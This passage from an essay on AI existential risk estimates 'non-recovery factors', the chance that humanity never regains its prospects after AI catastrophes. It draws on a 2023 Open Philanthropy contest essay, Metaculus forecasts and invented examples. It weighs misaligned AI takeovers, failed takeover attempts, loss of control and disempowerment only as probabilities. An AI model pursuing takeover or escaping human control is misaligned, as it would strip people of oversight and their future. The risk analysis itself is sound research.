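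Carlsmith discusses this problem in a footnote on Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which refers to humanity's potential. If that potential is measured by the best future still open to humanity, an AI regime that was never going to give power back might not have destroyed it. Very good futures could remain "open" in the sense that the regime could choose them, just as Carlsmith could jump out of a window, though he won't.

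Carlsmith also considers a definition based on the expected value of the future, like the ones Greaves examines. Oddly, learning that the universe is much smaller than people thought could then count as an existential catastrophe, even though people had only received bad news. It also matters whose probabilities the definition uses, and when, since someone's first guess might differ from what they would believe after thinking for six months. He leaves these questions unresolved.

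The non-recovery factor avoids part of the difficulty because it depends on how likely people are to regain their prospects and doesn't require a date when the loss became permanent. Suppose people have a 30% chance of regaining control in the first decade after losing it, and the chance halves each decade after that until they succeed. Recovery is possible in every decade, but the chance that it never happens is about 51%.

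The starting point makes a large difference. If people still haven't regained control after fifty years, the chance that they never will is about 98%. Two forecasters who agree about how events would unfold could therefore give different factors, one 0.51 for losing control and the other 0.98 for having been without it for fifty years.

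## An estimate that includes recovery, and what recovery does to the total

Takeovers, failed attempts, collapses and gradual losses of power each have their own non-recovery factor. To get one factor for AI catastrophes in general, a forecaster also has to estimate how common each kind is. In 2023, a team attempted something similar in *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest. One of the contest's two questions was how likely humanity is to suffer an existential catastrophe "due to loss of control over an AGI system" if someone develops AGI by 2070 (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

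The team estimated about 6%. Unlike most forecasters, they also published an estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that humanity recovers from, so readers can see how much recovery reduces the total.

### How the team built the estimate

The team started with a 26% chance of an AI-related catastrophe, given AGI by 2070. In May 2023, Metaculus users gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% in some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. The team multiplied these to get 17%, then divided by 65%, their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070, taken from a model by Ajeya Cotra, to get 26%.

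Next they drew a tree of the ways such a catastrophe could come about. It has four levels, and every probability assumes that a catastrophe happens:

- **Competition:** a 60% chance that AI labs or countries try to win at all costs for more than a year.
- **Take-off speed:** a 50% chance that AI advances quickly from AGI to superintelligence if competition is intense, and 30% if it is mild.
- **Number of leading AIs:** a 30% to 75% chance that one system becomes dominant before any rival reaches AGI, depending on the first two levels.
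- **Alignment:** a 50% to 80% chance that the AI is misaligned, depending on the first three.

One of the tree's 16 branches combines intense competition, a fast take-off, several leading AIs and misalignment. It accounts for 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 9.6%, of all the catastrophes.

The team then estimated what share of the catastrophes in each branch would involve loss of control, meaning that people couldn't limit, redirect or stop what an AI was doing. The other catastrophes come from people misusing AI they still control, for example to design a pathogen. The team put the share with loss of control at 70% in the branch above and 1% in the one with mild competition, a slow take-off and a single aligned AGI.

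Finally, they estimated how often the damage would be unrecoverable. With loss of control, their highest value was 80%. Without it, their values ranged from 20% to 55%. They went no lower than 20% because they thought AI-assisted pandemics and nuclear wars too devastating, and no higher than 55% because they expected people who still controlled an AI to have some way of limiting the damage. Since they raised these values with competition, speed, the number of AIs and misalignment, the 80% and the 55% should both apply to the 9.6% branch. Its non-recovery factor would then be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.55, or about 0.73.

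### The results with and without loss of control

Adding up the branches gives the following results, all conditional on AGI by 2070. The last column divides the unrecoverable catastrophes by the total.

| Kind of catastrophe | Unrecoverable | Recoverable | Total | Non-recovery factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With loss of control | 5.7% | 3.3% | 9.1% | About 0.63 |
| Without loss of control | 6.0% | 10.9% | 16.9% | About 0.35 |
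| All AI-related catastrophes | 11.7% | 14.3% | 26.0% | 0.45 |

By these estimates, humanity would recover from slightly more than half of AI-related catastrophes, and from more than a third even with loss of control. The 0.63 is higher than Carlsmith's 0.38, as one would expect, because killing a tenth of humanity is far worse than the trillion dollars of damage in his estimate.

The 5.7% is the chance that a catastrophe involves loss of control and is also unrecoverable. The team labels it "p(existential catastrophe | LoC)", where LoC is loss of control, and the vertical bar makes it easy to misread as the chance of an existential catastrophe once control has been lost. Once a catastrophe with loss of control has happened, the chance that it is unrecoverable is 63%.

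Catastrophes without loss of control are nearly twice as likely in the table but less often permanent, so the two kinds contribute about equally to existential risk. The team therefore urged Open Philanthropy to work on AI-assisted pandemics and nuclear war as well as misaligned AI. They added that this conclusion would hold even under a much more pessimistic view of recovery. If 95% of the catastrophes with loss of control were unrecoverable, they would account for 8.6 percentage points of existential risk and the others for 6.0, and the overall factor would rise from 0.45 to 0.56.

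### How far to trust the estimate

The branch probabilities are best guesses, given as single numbers instead of ranges. The team warned that a proper analysis of the uncertainty might change their conclusions. They put the chance of a single leading AI at 50% in their published branches but at 54% in their summary. Because no branch has a factor above 0.8, moving four percentage points between branches would change the overall factor by at most about 0.03.

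The essay didn't win a prize in the contest, which had 135 submissions and six winners (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Schukraft says that different judges could reasonably have picked different winners, so the result is weak evidence of the essay's quality.

The 26% is probably too high, even if every input is right. Dividing 17% by 65% assumes that all AI catastrophes before 2100 happen in futures where AGI arrives by 2070. If a fifth of them happened in other futures, perhaps because AGI arrived in 2080, the result would be 21%. Metaculus users have also changed their forecasts. In August 2025, on Tamay's question *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), they put the chance of a fall that large at 35%. By June 2026, they put the chance that AI would be the cause at 25%. With these forecasts, the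 same calculation gives about 13%, and the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe falls from 11.7% to about 6%.

None of this affects the 0.45, because changing the 26% changes the recoverable and unrecoverable catastrophes in the same proportion. The 0.45 depends on the tree, the split by loss of control and the team's judgements about recovery, and they say the evidence behind their estimates varies in quality. They gathered the most evidence on competition, including a median gap of seven to nine months between the leading AI model and the runner-up, measured by the computation used, and a rise in AI-related bills passed into law from 6 in 2016 to 37 in 2022. Even so, they remained very uncertain whether AI labs would try to win at all costs. On recovery, they relied mostly on general arguments, such as how deadly a designed pathogen could be.

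The team points out that Metaculus users' forecasts imply a similar risk of existential catastrophe, 12%. This is 17% multiplied by 68%, the forecast chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people. But the 12% isn't conditional on AGI by 2070, while the team's 11.7% is. Dividing the 12% by 65% to make it conditional, as the team did for its own figure, gives 18%. The two estimates also aren't independent, because both start from the same 17%.

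A bigger problem is that the team counts a global dystopia as unrecoverable if there is less than a 50% chance of returning to pre-catastrophe levels within 1,000 years. A disaster with a 45% chance of recovery would therefore count as wholly unrecoverable, and one with a 55% chance as wholly recoverable. The deadline also excludes slower recoveries. Rodriguez guessed that survivors might need a couple of thousand years to regain today's technology, which would count as recovery under Ord's definition but not under this one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends reporting a failure to recover by some date only as that, since it doesn't show that the loss is permanent.

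For pandemics, the team assumed that losing 95% of the population would be enough to collapse civilisation, because survivors couldn't easily reach the remaining fossil fuels. Two small Metaculus questions offer a rough check on whether such a loss would last. The 44 forecasters on *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling* (2021) gave a 29% chance of extinction within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million, about 5% of today's. The 31 forecasters on *Will human population size recover to 5 billion by 3000CE* gave a 61% chance of recovery if people avoided extinction for those 20 years. Together these imply a 43% chance (0.71 × 0.61) of getting back to 5 billion by 3000.

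Under the team's 50% rule, the fall in population would be unrecoverable, but the same fall followed by 20 years of survival would be recoverable. Neither number is specific to AI, and five billion people living under permanent AI rule would count as a population recovery. Still, these forecasters didn't think a 95% loss would by itself determine whether the population recovered.

The main objection in the comments came from a reader named David. He doubted that an AI-designed pandemic would need a different defence from other pandemics, since early detection, quarantine, contact tracing and fast vaccine production would all still help. The team replied that AI might create highly novel strains. They had also argued in the essay that attackers have a large advantage over defenders. David also said the team had ignored cyberattacks. They agreed, and admitted they should have talked to some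 researchers instead of relying so heavily on published work.

If better defences made recovery more likely, the factor without loss of control might fall to the team's minimum of 0.20, which would make the overall factor 0.35. But defences could also stop some pandemics from becoming catastrophes, which would affect the overall factor differently.

### Combining different kinds of catastrophe

The overall non-recovery factor is a weighted average. For each kind of catastrophe, multiply its share of all catastrophes by its own factor, then add up the results:

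P(no recovery | catastrophe) = share₁ × factor₁ + share₂ × factor₂ + …

In the contest essay, catastrophes with loss of control have a 35% share and a factor of 0.63, while the others have a 65% share and a factor of 0.35. The overall factor is therefore 0.35 × 0.63 + 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.45. The formula works only if the shares add to 100% and no catastrophe belongs to two kinds. The team used a rule to assign overlapping cases to one kind. For example, if a misaligned AI damaged public debate so badly that a nuclear war followed, they would count it only under loss of control.

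All the numbers in the next example are invented. The triggering event is an AI catastrophe of any of the four kinds in the preceding sections. The last kind covers only gradual losses of power, so that it doesn't overlap with takeovers.

| Kind of catastrophe | Share | Non-recovery factor | Share × factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed takeover | 50% | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Failed takeover attempt | 25% | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
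| Collapse with no AI left running | 15% | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Disempowerment that people could reverse | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.57 |

Someone could therefore believe that AI rule would almost always last and still expect humanity to recover from 43% of AI catastrophes. The result depends on some inputs much more than others:

| Change to the example | Overall factor |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.57 |
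| Completed takeovers 70%, failed attempts 5% | 0.75 |
| Completed takeovers 20%, failed attempts 55% | 0.30 |
| Collapses 25%, failed attempts 15% | 0.58 |
| Reversible disempowerment 20%, failed attempts 15% | 0.61 |
| Factor for completed takeovers 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Factor for collapses 0.5 | 0.61 |

The share of completed takeovers affects the total most. Moving ten percentage points from failed attempts to completed takeovers adds 0.09 to the total, while moving them to collapses adds 0.015. In the original example, two thirds of takeover attempts succeed. If only about a quarter did, the overall factor would be 0.30, even if AI rule were just as hard to end. So when the triggering event is any AI catastrophe, people's ability to defeat takeover attempts may matter more than their ability to overthrow an AI that has already won.

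The overall factor and the total risk can move in opposite directions, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that preventing the more recoverable catastrophes can make the remaining ones look worse on average while total risk falls. Using the contest essay's numbers, suppose better defences prevented half of the catastrophes without loss of control, and the rest were as hard to recover from as before. The chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe would fall from 11.7% to 8.7%, but the overall factor would rise from 0.45 to 0.50, which on its own would make the defences look harmful.

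To get the total existential risk, a forecaster also has to add permanent losses that happen without the triggering event:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × overall factor + P(permanent loss without that catastrophe)

The contest essay leaves out the second term. Its list of dangers includes stable totalitarianism and a future stuck with mediocre values, but its 26% comes from a question about a tenth of humanity dying, so it excludes a dictatorship that used AI to rule forever without mass deaths. If such outcomes had a 3% chance, including them would raise the total from 11.7% to 14.7%.

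### Discounting for recovery twice

The factor of 0.57 does not apply to every published risk figure. Ord's 1 in 10 already excludes catastrophes from which humanity recovers, so multiplying it by 0.57 to get 5.7% would adjust for recovery twice. If the 0.57 is right, dividing his 10% by it gives the chance of any AI catastrophe of the four kinds, about 18%.

Multiplying is correct when the figure and the factor cover the same triggering event. If someone puts the chance of any of the four kinds of AI catastrophe at 20%, the chance of a permanent one is 20% × 0.57, or about 11%. Multiplying by 0.57 again would count the discount twice and give 6.5%, which is too low. Likewise, the contest essay's 11.7% is its 26% after the discount of 0.45, so it should not be discounted again.

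Samotsvety's 25% needs a different factor. It covers a completed takeover of unspecified duration, so the example's factor for completed takeovers applies:

| Figure | Outcome it covers | Multiply by | Chance of permanent catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 1 | 10% |
| Samotsvety, 25% | Misaligned AI takeover | 0.95 | About 24% |
| Invented, 20% | Any of the four kinds of AI catastrophe | 0.57 | About 11% |

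Multiplying the 25% by 0.57 would give 14%, but this would discount for failed attempts twice, because Samotsvety's forecast had already excluded them. With the example's numbers, an undefined "p(doom)" of 20% could mean an 11%, 19% or 20% chance of a permanent catastrophe.
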